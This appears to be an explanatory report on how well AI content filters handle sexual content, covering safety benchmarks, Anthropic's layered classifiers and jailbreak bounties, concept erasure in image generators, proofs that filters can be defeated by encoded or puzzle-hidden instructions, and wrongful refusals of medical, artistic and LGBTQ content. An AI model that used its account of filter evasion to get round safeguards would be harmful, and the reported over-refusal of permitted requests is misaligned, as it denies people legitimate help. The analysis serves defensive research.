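Most of these investigations concern pictures, which harm identifiable people more directly than text does. For text, *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) compares 20 commercial models on ten subjects, including sexually explicit content. Contreras ran the tests between 21 May and 9 June 2025, using software made by his company, Aymara.

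Contreras wrote a policy for each subject, and an AI system turned each policy into 25 prompts designed to provoke a violation. The same system then graded every answer as safe or unsafe. A second AI system looked for prompts that had been graded inconsistently, and Contreras removed two of the 25 sexual-content prompts as a result. The 20 models each answered the remaining 23, giving 460 answers on sexual content.

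| Subject | Average share of safe answers | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 95.7% | 77.3% | 100% |
| Hate speech and bias | 91.1% | 68.2% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 79.5% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Sexually explicit content | 60.0% | 8.7% | 100% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 53.8% | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| Privacy and impersonation | 24.3% | 9.1% | 45.5% |

On average, the models gave unsafe answers to two in five of the sexual-content prompts. Scores varied more on this subject than on any other in the study. At least one model passed all 23 prompts, while Cohere's Command R passed only two. xAI's Grok 3 was not among the very worst, as it scored at least 40.9% on each of the ten subjects, including sexual content. Grok's later failures with pictures therefore don't seem to result from an unusual willingness to write explicit text, at least in this version.

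The average depends heavily on Contreras's policy, which was stricter than some providers' own rules. It banned erotic and sexually explicit writing, including suggestive dialogue, whether the characters were real or fictional. It had no exception for science or education, although some of the examples he gave to the prompt generator were framed as educational questions. A model that correctly followed OpenAI's policy, which has such exceptions, could therefore fail this test. The grader couldn't apply Contreras's policy consistently to the two discarded prompts, one with an educational framing and the other about a video game for adults.

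The comparison between subjects is also shaky because Contreras gave the generator detailed extra instructions to make the sexual prompts more explicit and challenging, but did not do the same for misinformation or self-harm. Some of the gap between 60% and 95.7% may therefore come from harder prompts. The instructions also steered the generator away from stories and scripts, so the results show little about erotic fiction or roleplay, which are probably among the more common requests for sexual content.

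The automated grading matched a human grader's fairly well. A person who couldn't see the AI system's verdicts graded 226 answers from across the study and agreed with the system on 93% of them. Their agreement was 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The person agreed with 89% of the system's "unsafe" verdicts. But Contreras spread the 226 answers evenly across ten subjects, so only about 23 concerned sexual content, which is one of the harder subjects to grade.

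The individual scores are also rough, because each model was tested on only 23 prompts. The median score was 65%, or 15 passes. If the prompts were a random sample of all prompts of this type, the true pass rate of a model with that score could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 81%. Contreras found no statistically significant difference between any two models' overall scores after correcting for the number of comparisons. Command R's two passes out of 23 are clearly worse than a perfect score, but the order of the models in the middle means very little.

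These tests also accessed the models through developer interfaces with default settings, not through the consumer chatbots. The results mainly reflect how each company had trained its model, together with any filter built into the interface. A company may add stricter filters to its own app, while other businesses that deploy the model may not add any. OpenAI's own sexual-content scores for its 2026 text models look far better than the 60% average, but OpenAI wrote the prompts and graded the answers against its own policy, so it's unclear how much of the difference is progress.

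### Attempts that nobody counted

Each percentage from these tests applies only to a selected set of prompts. Reuters chose requests that any strict product should decline, while Contreras and OpenAI commissioned adversarial prompts. The results therefore can't be read as rates for ordinary users, or for someone who adapts after each refusal.

Collections of published pictures can't show how often a filter fails, because they don't include the number of attempts. Finding 50 forbidden pictures on a public site could mean that the filter missed 50 of 100 attempts or 50 of 50,000. Each picture would do the same harm to the person it showed in either case. WIRED's search therefore proves that the site was hosting forbidden pictures, but it can't be used to calculate a miss rate.

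Estimates of the total output disagree. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in January that Grok had made three million images of this kind. IBTimes UK calls them explicit, while Engadget, apparently referring to the same estimate, writes of millions of "sexualized" images over 11 days, a wider term that can include a bikini. Three million in 11 days is about 11,400 an hour on average, but NewsX reports an estimated peak of 6,700 an hour. An average can't exceed the peak, so either the estimates cover different things or at least one is wrong. Either rate would be very high. For comparison, one of the largest deepfake forums held 43,000 sexual videos at its height in 2023, according to a New York Times article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026).

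Running the same prompts repeatedly also distorts the count of misses. When OpenAI tested the thinking mode of Images 2.0, the first run of 3,112 prompts produced too few forbidden pictures to measure the filters, so OpenAI reran the prompts until it had 6,944 pictures. This was a sensible way to get more data, but it did not double the variety of the test. If one prompt reliably confuses a filter, running it three times can add three misses with the same cause. The test also differs from real use, where users are more varied and a few are more persistent.

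The people who test chatbots have a stake in the results. Mindgard and Aymara sell tests, so a striking failure is good advertising for them. OpenAI wants its safeguards to look effective, and it decides which of its tests to publish. Journalists have a story when a product fails, but usually not when it refuses a request. These interests don't make the findings false, and the BBC and Axios both examined some of Mindgard's evidence. But published results are likely to contain more failures than a random sample of tests would. The refusals that Axios and Euronews Next recorded are valuable because such results often go unreported.

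The companies hold most of the missing numbers. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had changed Grok to prevent users from altering the clothing in photographs and had added "further proactive checks" to find prohibited pictures. The Commissioner concluded that the companies had not "demonstrated the effectiveness of these safeguards", IBTimes UK reports. xAI could have reported how many such requests it received before and after the change, what share it blocked, and the results of an independent check on a random sample of the pictures Grok delivered. Outside testers can't produce any of these figures, because most of Grok's pictures are private and there is no public record of the requests it declines.

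## Can a filter be built that no prompt defeats?

Nobody has built such a filter for a chatbot that answers freely, and there are theoretical reasons to doubt that anyone can. Providers can still make successful attacks rare by combining filters that make different mistakes and by limiting how often a blocked user can try again.

Suppose the main model answers every request it receives, the input filter misses 10% of forbidden requests and the output filter misses 5% of forbidden answers. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of forbidden requests get past both filters (0.10 × 0.05). But if the output filter misses half of what the input filter missed, 5% get past both (0.10 × 0.50), even though each filter's overall miss rate is unchanged. All of the output filter's misses are then on requests that the input filter also missed, so the output filter alone would let through the same 5%.

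The table gives the chance of at least one success in each case, if every attempt is independent.

| Attempts | Independent errors (0.5% per attempt) | Overlapping errors (5% per attempt) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 40% |
| 20 | 10% | 64% |
| 200 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

A second filter that makes different mistakes may therefore help a provider more than one with a slightly lower miss rate. A second copy of the same classifier is nearly useless. A filter that examines the finished picture has different evidence from one that reads the request, so their errors should overlap less. For example, the errors of OpenAI's two layers for Images 2.0 were fairly close to independent.

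Limits on attempts help in both cases. If the provider suspends an account after ten blocked requests, the person has a 5% chance of success before the suspension if errors are independent and a 40% chance if they overlap. But someone with 20 accounts gets 200 attempts again, so the provider also has to detect when several accounts belong to one person. It should also count blocks over a short period, because with a 1% false-alarm rate, an innocent user would collect ten blocks in about a thousand requests.

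Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from each block. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disciplined Diffusion* that a plain yes or no from a filter lets users search for its boundary. Their system instead returns the picture with the offending parts blurred. This gives users less to learn from, but the blur still shows that a filter acted.

### Constitutional Classifiers

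Anthropic has published unusually long tests of layered filters that it built to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version of the filters.

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that describes forbidden content and similar content that is permitted. For chemical weapons, the rules forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals and allow explanations of school chemistry. A language model without refusal training writes example requests and answers for each rule. The engineers then translate the examples, reword them and add known styles of jailbreak. They train language models on the results to act as filters. When the rules change, the engineers can generate new examples instead of asking people to relabel old ones.

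The first version had separate input and output filters. After each token, the output filter estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on the great majority of questions in a subject, and offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 people actively took part and, by Anthropic's estimate, spent more than 3,000 hours on it. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a method that obtained answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

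The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it impractical as a product. The test exposed a programming error in the surrounding application, which could send users up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had correctly flagged an answer.

Sharma and colleagues replayed a random sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards:

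| Safeguards | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and input filter | 2% |
| Refusal training and both filters | 0.5% |

The input filter made the largest difference. The output filter then stopped three quarters of what got past it, so the two filters' errors can't have overlapped completely. The rate without safeguards is low because many participants, trying to get past the filters, had altered their questions so much that even an unprotected model gave no harmful answer.

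An improved version that targeted chemical-weapons content was much more usable. It blocked 95% of a set of automatically generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. The 95% comes from an easier kind of test than the prototype faced, because no person was adapting to this version's responses. Anthropic later wrote that a bug bounty on the first generation had found one universal jailbreak. The 2025 paper doesn't report this jailbreak, which may have come from a later round.

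### Judging the request and the answer together

The first version's output filter checked answers without access to the request, and further testing showed that it could miss harmful answers whose meaning depended on what the user had asked. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two filters with one "exchange classifier", which reads the request and then checks the answer in that context as the model writes it.

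This filter was more robust but took 50% more compute to run, so the researchers added a lighter filter in front of it. The lighter filter checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the heavier filter. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because each leads to a second check rather than a refusal. The lighter filter used about a third as much compute as the heavier one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the lighter check takes 1 unit of compute and the heavier one takes 3, the average is 1.3 units per exchange (1 + 0.10 × 3) instead of 3.

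The final version replaces the small filter with a linear probe, a formula applied to numbers the main model already computes as it processes and generates text. The probe has the same form as the last stage of an ordinary classifier, z = w·x + b, but takes x from inside the main model. For one publicly available model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate filter.

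A probe that scores every token could stop an answer because of one stray word. During training, the researchers therefore average z over 16 tokens. They also had to deal with answers that begin innocently. Two love stories, to take a case closer to this subject, may share an opening although only one becomes explicit. If training labels every part of the explicit story as forbidden, the probe gets contradictory lessons about the opening. The researchers avoid most of this by giving each position t a weight in training:

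wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z/τ)

Here zₜ is the averaged total at that position, the sum runs over all positions, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest totals. With τ = 1 and totals of −2, 0 and 3, the last position gets about 95% of the weight and the first less than 1%. Training then concentrates on the part that looks forbidden, and the opening has little effect.

When the probe flags an exchange, a separate classifier also examines it, and the system combines their scores as 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier). On a fixed set of jailbreak attempts, this pair did better than either component alone and better than a pair of separate classifiers that used more compute. Scores from the probe and a separate classifier also agreed less than scores from two separate classifiers. These results show, on a real system, the benefit of varied layers described in the worked example.

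Paid testers then attacked each version. In the table, a serious finding is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| Version | Relative filter cost | Serious findings | Test queries | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
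| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then expensive filter | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version clearly saves computing, with an overhead that Anthropic puts at roughly 1% of what Claude Opus 4 needs to run. The gain in robustness is less certain because serious findings were so rare. If the first and last versions were equally strong, a difference at least this favourable to the last one would arise by chance about one time in seven. The three newer versions together had 8 findings in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first, which is better evidence of an improvement. But the questions and payments changed between rounds, so even that comparison is rough.

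Anthropic also says the refusal rate is 87% lower than the original system's, comparing 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The rate is about a third lower than that of the rebuilt version in the table.

By January 2026, after about 1,700 hours of testing, no tester had found a universal jailbreak for the final version. That is encouraging, but the previous version had also survived its paid test, and expert testers outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

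### Would this work for sexual content?

The design should also work for sexual content. An engineer can write a constitution about erotica as easily as one about chemicals, and Sharma and colleagues intended the rules to be replaceable. An exchange classifier would be suitable too, because it could tell a translated sex scene from a newly written one.

Anthropic's tests focus on universal jailbreaks because building a weapon takes many steps, and one correct answer leaves a person far from finishing. But one sexual picture of a real person is harmful by itself. The 2025 prototype looks weaker by that standard, because at least four reports contained a sufficiently detailed answer even to its most resistant question. Some of these answers were probably of little use, since Sharma and colleagues found that long, rambling ones could satisfy the automatic grader. Still, a filter for intimate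 imagery should be judged on whether anyone succeeds once, and these tests were not designed to measure that.

Output quality also matters less for explicit content than for chemical instructions. Cunningham and colleagues found that two disguised styles of request cut Claude's accuracy on a hard science test from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. Chemical instructions need to be correct to be useful, so that loss offers some protection. A nude picture of a classmate can do harm even if it is clumsily made.

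A filter for sexual content would probably also block more harmless requests than one for chemical weapons at the same miss rate. Few people ask a chatbot about nerve agents, but many ask about relationships, bodies, art and health. The false-alarm rate varied by subject even within Anthropic's work. When the researchers applied their improved method to the prototype's wider set of weapons, the rate was about 1.74%, well above the 0.38 percentage points for chemical weapons alone.

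Detecting nudity is easier than judging whether a paragraph of chemistry is dangerous, but an output filter can't tell whether the person pictured consented. The layered design should therefore work well against explicit pictures of invented adults and much less well against intimate pictures of real people, unless the provider also restricts what users can do with uploaded photographs.

### Removing the ability itself

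A generator that can't draw nudity would need no filter for it. Developers have tried to build one by removing explicit pictures from the training data and by changing the generator's weights after training.

Filtering the training data still leaves many explicit pictures in it. Suppose a collection has a billion pictures, 3% of them explicit, and the filter misses 5% of those. The generator still learns from 1.5 million explicit pictures. It also learns what bodies look like from paintings and pictures of people in swimwear. The standard example is Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers trained it on filtered data. *PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that it still produced unsafe pictures for 48.8% of the sexual prompts tested, compared with 72.6% for the older version 1.4.

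Changing the weights can work better. In concept erasure, developers train a finished generator further so that it no longer produces a concept when a prompt names it. The table compares this with other defences, using results from Jing and colleagues and from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues. The last column shows how much each defence reduced the number of exposed body parts that an automatic detector found across four sets of prompts.

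| Defence | What it changes | Unsafe pictures from sexual prompts | Detected nudity removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | Nothing | 72.6% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Training data | 48.8% | 47.5–66.4% |
| ESD, a concept-erasure method | Weights | Not tested | 63.9–85.3% |
| UCE, a concept-editing method | Weights | 13.9% | Not tested |
| SafeGen | Weights that handle the image | 2.5% | 92.7–99.4% |
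| Image safety filter | Nothing in the generator | Not tested | 71.2–74.7% |
| PromptSafe | Adds a vector to the prompt | 2.0% | Not tested |
| Disciplined Diffusion | Blurs parts of the picture | Not tested | 96.7–99.7% |

SafeGen has the best results among the methods that change the weights, and two separate research groups found it effective. This is probably because it suppresses explicit regions of the image regardless of the prompt. ESD works through the text, so a prompt that produces the same picture with different words may still succeed. SafeGen's protection is narrow, though. On political prompts, it produced almost as many unsafe pictures as the unprotected generator.

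PromptSafe and Disciplined Diffusion leave the generator able to make unsafe pictures. For PromptSafe, Jing and colleagues trained vectors that steer the generator from an unsafe prompt towards a similar safe picture, and a small network steers more strongly when the prompt looks more dangerous. Averaged over sexual, violent, political and disturbing prompts, 2.36% of PromptSafe's pictures were unsafe, against 6.22%, 8.33% and 11.07% for the three best alternatives. On sexual prompts alone, it tied with the best of them at 1.99%. That percentage is consistent with 4 unsafe pictures from 201 prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%.

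These defences can also damage harmless pictures. When Jing and colleagues gave safety more weight in training, unsafe sexual output fell from 66.5% to 1.0%, but a score for how well pictures matched their prompts also fell, from 26.3 to 20.3. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with CLIP, the model that many generators use to interpret prompts. An earlier method, Safe-CLIP, retrained CLIP to treat unsafe captions like safe ones, and CLIP's accuracy at recognising ordinary pictures fell by 22%. Safe-CLIP matched each unsafe caption with one fixed safe caption, sometimes on an unrelated subject. SafeR-CLIP used the closest safe caption instead and recovered up to 8 points of accuracy.

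Most of these results come from fixed lists of prompts. When Jing and colleagues ran adaptive tests with access to PromptSafe's internals, unsafe output rose from 6.25% in that set-up to 9.13% and 11.00%. Other defences have fared far worse. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

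Removing a model's ability to generate explicit content is most useful in a hosted chatbot, because someone who downloads a generator may be able to retrain it to restore the ability. Removal is less attractive for text models, because a model that had learned nothing about sex couldn't answer a question about contraception.

### What the theory rules out

Two groups of researchers have proved that certain filters can't work perfectly. Their proofs depend on assumptions that fit some kinds of content better than others.

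Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, first consider whether a filter can identify malicious programs. Rice's theorem establishes that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A filter therefore can't identify every program that behaves maliciously. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which real computers don't have. It also applies only to programs, so it has little bearing on erotic stories or pictures.

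Their next result covers ordinary text of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, that a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it, and that the filter has access only to the output, not to which codes the user knows. For any forbidden text and any permitted one, some reversible code turns the first into the second. Any permitted text could therefore be a forbidden one in code, and the filter can't rule this out from the output alone. To be certain of blocking all forbidden content, it would have to block everything.

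The proof is sound, but each of its assumptions is demanding. Models make mistakes when they apply complicated codes, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, although tools that run programs can help. An exchange classifier checks the request as well as the answer, so it has evidence that the filter in the proof lacks. The proof also treats coded text as being as bad as readable text. That makes sense for weapons instructions, but a provider that mainly wants to keep users from stumbling on explicit text may not mind text that must be decoded to be read.

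Glukhov and colleagues add that users can sometimes assemble forbidden material from answers that are each permitted. A filter that judges each answer alone cannot prevent this. They conclude that providers should treat this as a computer security problem by controlling access and monitoring users, much as the worked example suggests.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to reach its results. Its main theorem is about an input filter that runs much faster than the main model, can't inspect the model's internals, and must let through a large and varied supply of harmless prompts.

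The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. One kind requires squaring a number many times and keeping only the remainder after division by a large number N. If N is 77 and the starting number is 2, ten squarings, one after another, give 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can use a shortcut and get 16 almost at once. When N is large enough, nobody knows how to find the shortcut in reasonable time without being told the factors. If a prompt hides an instruction in such a puzzle, a model with enough time can solve it, but a filter that runs for less time can't tell that the puzzle contains an instruction.

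Ball and colleagues conclude that, if such puzzles exist, there are models for which no fast input filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Two other theorems cover slower filters but assume that the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key. Another theorem extends the result to filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them.

For output filters, they prove that a model can exist whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The proof requires a kind of harm that is very hard to recognise. They note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Visible nudity is relatively easy to recognise, but lack of consent isn't.

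These theorems all prove that some model or some prompt defeats the filter, but not how common such prompts are or how long a person would need to find one for a particular chatbot. Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. They cite the 2016 attack on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, in which thieves took over $60 million through a flaw that had seemed theoretical. That is a good reason not to promise perfect safety, but a filter that cuts successful attempts from 14% to 0.5% is still worth keeping.

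Their broader claim, that no filter outside the model can make it safe, also doesn't rule out filters that use the model's internals. Anthropic's probe reads the numbers that the main model produces after interpreting a prompt, so the main theorem doesn't apply to it. The probe can still make mistakes, but not because it has less computing time than the model.

Glukhov and colleagues do describe one way to get a guarantee, which is to allow only outputs that someone has approved in advance. The art centre's staff could approve fifty posters and let the chatbot choose among them. No prompt could then produce a picture the staff hadn't seen, but a visitor who wanted a poster for a new class would have to wait for someone to make one.

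## What legitimate content do filters block by mistake?

Filters mistakenly block medical photographs, fiction, art and ordinary writing about women and LGBTQ people.

### When most requests are harmless

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which 1%, or 100,000, are forbidden. Its filter blocks 95% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It therefore blocks 95,000 forbidden requests (0.95 × 100,000) and 99,000 permitted ones (0.01 × 9,900,000). Only 49% of the requests it blocks are forbidden (95,000/194,000), even though it classifies 99% of all requests correctly.

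The table shows the same filter at three thresholds, with invented error rates.

| Threshold | Forbidden: caught | Forbidden: missed | Permitted: blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 85,000 (85%) | 15,000 | 19,800 (0.2%) | 81% |
| 0.5 | 95,000 (95%) | 5,000 | 99,000 (1%) | 49% |
| 0.3 | 98,000 (98%) | 2,000 | 297,000 (3%) | 25% |

Lowering the filter's threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 blocks about 8 more permitted requests for each extra forbidden one it catches. Lowering it further to 0.3 blocks 66 more permitted requests for each extra forbidden one, because the forbidden requests that remain look much like permitted ones.

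These results depend on how rare forbidden requests are. If only 0.1% of requests were forbidden, 9% of the blocks at the middle threshold would be correct, compared with 99% on a test set in which half the items are forbidden. A provider that tests its filter on such a set may badly underestimate what share of its blocks will be mistaken.

The average false-alarm rate also doesn't show whose requests are wrongly blocked. Suppose a filter has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and questions about bodies and sex make up 1% of permitted requests but half of the false alarms. The filter then blocks 50% of those questions and about 0.5% of other permitted requests.

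### Three cloud products compared

Commercial filters differ even more than the rows of that table. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* tested the built-in filters of three large, unnamed cloud platforms, finishing before 10 March 2025. The researchers switched on every safety filter at its strictest setting, then sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious ones that had previously worked as jailbreaks. The last column of the table applies each input filter's error rates to the 10 million requests above.

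| Platform | Malicious prompts missed | Harmless prompts blocked | Share of blocks that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 0.1% | 84% |
| 2 | 9% | 0.6% | 61% |
| 3 | 7% | 13.1% | 7% |

Platform 3 caught two more malicious prompts than Platform 2 but also blocked 125 more harmless ones. The two-prompt difference could easily be chance. Most of Platform 3's false alarms were on maths questions. A deployer who picks the strictest setting may therefore block many more harmless prompts with hardly any gain in safety.

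The output filters caught at most two harmful answers on any platform. That is weak evidence about their quality, because the model itself often refused, leaving no harmful answer to catch.

Palo Alto Networks sells security products for AI systems, so, like Mindgard, it has a stake in the result. It did not name the products it tested, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The prompts covered many kinds of harm, and the table gives no separate miss rate for sexual content. A deployer would learn more by running a sample of its own harmless traffic through each setting.

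### Women's bodies and art

For The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through image classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. One picture, released by the US National Cancer Institute, demonstrated a clinical breast examination. Google's classifier gave it the highest score for "raciness", or sexual suggestiveness. Microsoft's rated it explicitly sexual with 82% confidence, and Amazon's labelled it explicit nudity. Microsoft's classifier also rated a picture of a pregnant belly sexually suggestive with 90% confidence.

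The journalists found that the classifiers rated women as racier than men in comparable pictures. Microsoft's classifier gave a photograph of two women in underwear a score of 96% and one of two men in underwear 14%. One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, then photographed himself bare-chested in long trousers and scored below 22%. When he put on a bra, the score rose to 97%, although he was covering more of his body. Both pictures showed the same person, so the bra almost certainly caused the jump.

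Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, suggested to The Guardian that straight men had probably labelled the training pictures, though nobody has confirmed this. Microsoft replied that its initial results did not suggest more false alarms for women than for men. The journalists chose their own photographs, so their examples don't show how often the error occurs. But in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) found that three widely used classifiers misclassified women more often than men, even in everyday scenes.

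These classifiers judge existing pictures. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured wrongful refusals by image generators. They had a language model write harmless prompts that sound risky, kept those that another model tended to refuse, and wrote a forbidden counterpart for each. The table gives their results for sexual content, counting any block or refusal.

| Image generator | Harmless prompts refused | Forbidden prompts refused |
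|---|---|---|
| Google's Imagen 3 | 68.0% | 100% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 62.0% | 99.5% |
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 36.5% | 100% |
| DALL-E 3 through the developer interface | 34.0% | 98.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with a safety checker | 7.5% | 16.5% |

These prompts were meant to cause mistakes, so the refusal rates for ordinary users should be far lower. A generator that refused 68% of ordinary life-drawing posters would be useless to an art centre. Bad labels can't explain the results, because when people checked samples of the prompts that an automatic judge had called harmless, they agreed with it on more than 92% in every category.

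Across all subjects, the generators that responded more safely to forbidden prompts also refused more harmless ones. But DALL-E 3's developer interface refused half as many harmless sexual-content prompts as Imagen 3, and nearly as many forbidden ones. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to its text filter, which uses a language model. A better filter can therefore block fewer harmless prompts while missing only slightly more forbidden ones.

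Rewording the prompts automatically worked less well. It cut DALL-E 3's refusals of harmless sexual-content prompts in ChatGPT from 36.5% to 7.0%, but only 66% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning, so an artist might get a different picture from the one she asked for.

The 2026 measurements of wrongful refusal by image models concern subjects other than explicit content. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Nano Banana 2 repeatedly refused one neutral prompt about the social environment for women in Bangladesh, failing on every attempt. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), GPT Image 2 wrongly refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital.

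### Health, gender and sexuality in text

Chatbots now rarely refuse ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on 400 questions in each of nine languages. Gemini 3 Flash refused none, and GPT-4o, the oldest model, refused 0.44%. That works out to 16 refusals, 14 of them in Swahili or Zulu and none in English, so a provider that tested only in English would have missed the problem. The questions covered medicine in general, and refusals could be more common for sexual health.

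Meta's Llama 3.1 models have refused legitimate requests about sex and abortion. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), the largest version refused to judge the statement that it is normal for married couples to have sexual relations, and gave a reason unrelated to the statement. For *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), researchers asked a small version to answer an abortion survey in the roles of 627 invented people. It refused to answer for 8% to 10% of them, depending on the run. The refusal rate was 75% for those whose race was "Other" and 8.1% for those who were white. These are failures of refusal training, so a deployer couldn't fix them by adjusting a content filter.

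Even an irrelevant attachment can make a model more cautious. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that adding a blank picture to harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts led models to refuse more of them, but had no such effect on neutral prompts.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared three language-model filters with a list of sexual words. The table shows how often each flagged web sentences that mentioned different groups.

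| Filter | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% |
| Sexual word list | 47.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% |

All these sentences had already triggered the word list or one of three other training-data filters, so the rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary text. The rates also include correct flags. If pornographic websites mention women and transgender people more often than men and cisgender people, part of each gap reflects real differences in the material.

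Two students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of what the three language-model filters flagged. One sentence that Qwen3Guard marked as controversial described how doctors examine warts. The 91.3% figure suggests many false alarms, but the sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the filters disagreed. The students were also deciding whether to remove text from a training collection, and someone might keep a sentence for training that they wouldn't want a chatbot to write.

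Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) found in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* that, across five moderation services, text about identity was more likely than other text to be suppressed by mistake. A likely cause, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), is that words for marginalised groups often appear in abusive training examples. A classifier can then learn to associate those words with abuse and flag neutral or supportive comments that contain them.

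*Queering the Audits* (2026) records the concerns of four workshop participants about filters that remove "sexually explicit" pictures from social media. They argued that these filters disproportionately remove pictures by drag performers and transgender creators, who may lose income and often can't find out what triggered the removal. Four people's concerns don't provide an error rate, but they describe harms, such as lost income, that error rates don't measure.

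### AI Dungeon in 2021

AI Dungeon is a text game in which a language model continues whatever story the player types. Its developer, Latitude, used OpenAI's models. In spring 2021, OpenAI told Latitude that some players' stories contained sexual material involving minors and demanded immediate action. According to Latitude's later account, *OpenAI and Filters*, the company could adopt OpenAI's filters or quickly build its own. OpenAI's filters would also have blocked the adult sex and fantasy violence that the game allowed, so Latitude built its own.

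Players soon found that the filter flagged harmless text. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports complaints that even "8-year-old laptop" triggered a warning. One player told Vice, for *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, that the filter had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle and had stopped a mother in another story from hugging her children goodbye. The filter apparently reacted to single words regardless of context. Nick Walton, Latitude's chief executive, acknowledged that these flags were errors.

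Human review made the false alarms more harmful. When the filter flagged a private story, a Latitude employee could read it. If the flag seemed right, the employee might read the player's other stories too. Many players were writing erotica about adults, which the rules allowed, and some told Vice that they used the game therapeutically. They hadn't expected a stranger to read their stories. Latitude needed people to correct the filter's mistakes, but doing so exposed innocent players' private writing. In the base-rate example, reviewers would read 99,000 permitted requests to confirm 95,000 forbidden ones.

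Latitude also let the software ban accounts automatically. The software banned some players by mistake and others over text the model had written. The game's rating in Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6, according to Utah Business.

In May, someone posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories on the message board 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces the leak to a contractor who was labelling data for OpenAI's own effort to detect the banned material. Latitude says OpenAI shared the stories without Latitude's knowledge. Labelling examples to make a filter more accurate can therefore create a privacy risk.

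Latitude ended human review in August 2021 and later apologised. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes a new agreement with OpenAI under which requests that triggered OpenAI's filter went to Latitude's own, slower models instead of being blocked. Players whose requests were flagged by mistake could then continue the story, but with slower responses. Latitude has since changed its main AI provider.

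AI Dungeon now generates several possible replies to each message and shows one that passes the filter. If the filter wrongly blocks 5% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will block all three of three replies only about once in 8,000 messages. But when all three replies are forbidden, a filter that misses 5% of forbidden replies will let at least one through about 14% of the time. The method therefore suits ordinary fiction better than material for which a single miss is serious.

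### How many false alarms are acceptable?

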